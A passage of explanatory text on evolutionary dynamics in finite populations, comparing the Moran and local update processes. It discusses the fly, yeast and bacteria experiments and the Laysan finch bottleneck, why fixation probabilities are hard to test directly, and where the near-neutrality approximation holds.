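Flies and bacteria reproduce without comparing payoffs, so the Moran process describes them better than the local update process. Within a single population, selection acts in the same direction under both processes at every composition, so results such as Kerr's can't show which process is right.

Both processes also keep the population size fixed, but real populations grow and shrink. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* discusses a later yeast experiment in which the population either settled into coexistence or collapsed, depending on the initial mix. A model with a fixed population size cannot produce a collapse. Even a brief period at low numbers increases drift. Stratton describes the Laysan finch, a Hawaiian bird with a main population of about 11,000. In 1973 two birds settled on another island and founded a population that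 has since stayed around 30 to 50. In theory, a population reduced to two birds loses a quarter of its genetic diversity in one generation, as much as the main population would lose in over 6,000 generations.

None of these experiments measured how often a single newcomer takes over, which is the central prediction of the finite-population theory. Buri's populations started with equal shares of each variant, and the microbial cultures were so large that chance hardly mattered. Mueller, Joshi and colleagues (2013) came closest, using laboratory flies, in *Effective population size and evolutionary dynamics*. They inferred from the flies' demography, rather than from counts of takeovers, that rare variants with an advantage of 1% or less are likely to vanish and that those with 10% or more are likely to spread.

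A direct test would be laborious. In the coordination game from the section on takeover probabilities, weak selection raised a single mutant's chance of taking over a population of 100 from 1% to 1.27%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 11,000 populations, each starting with one mutant. Buri's two series had 212 populations in total.

Cells don't copy one another, but near neutrality most reproduction and copying processes have the same formula for the fixation probability, apart from a constant that rescales the selection intensity. The formula also covers curved payoffs if the whole curve has been measured. In the yeast example, a lone producer's chance of taking over is lower than a neutral mutant's when calculated from the full curve, but higher when calculated from a straight line between the curve's endpoints.

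But near neutrality means that fitness differences are well below one divided by the population size. For Buri's flies, with about 18 effective gene copies, a difference of 1% is small enough. For fifty million bacteria, the limit is about 0.000002%, and Kerr's resistant strain grew 41% more slowly than the sensitive one. The reply therefore works for very small groups, such as the first cells of a tumour, where Coggan and Page consider finite-population effects particularly important, but not for a flask of bacteria. The shared formula also assumes a constant population size, which a growing tumour does not have.
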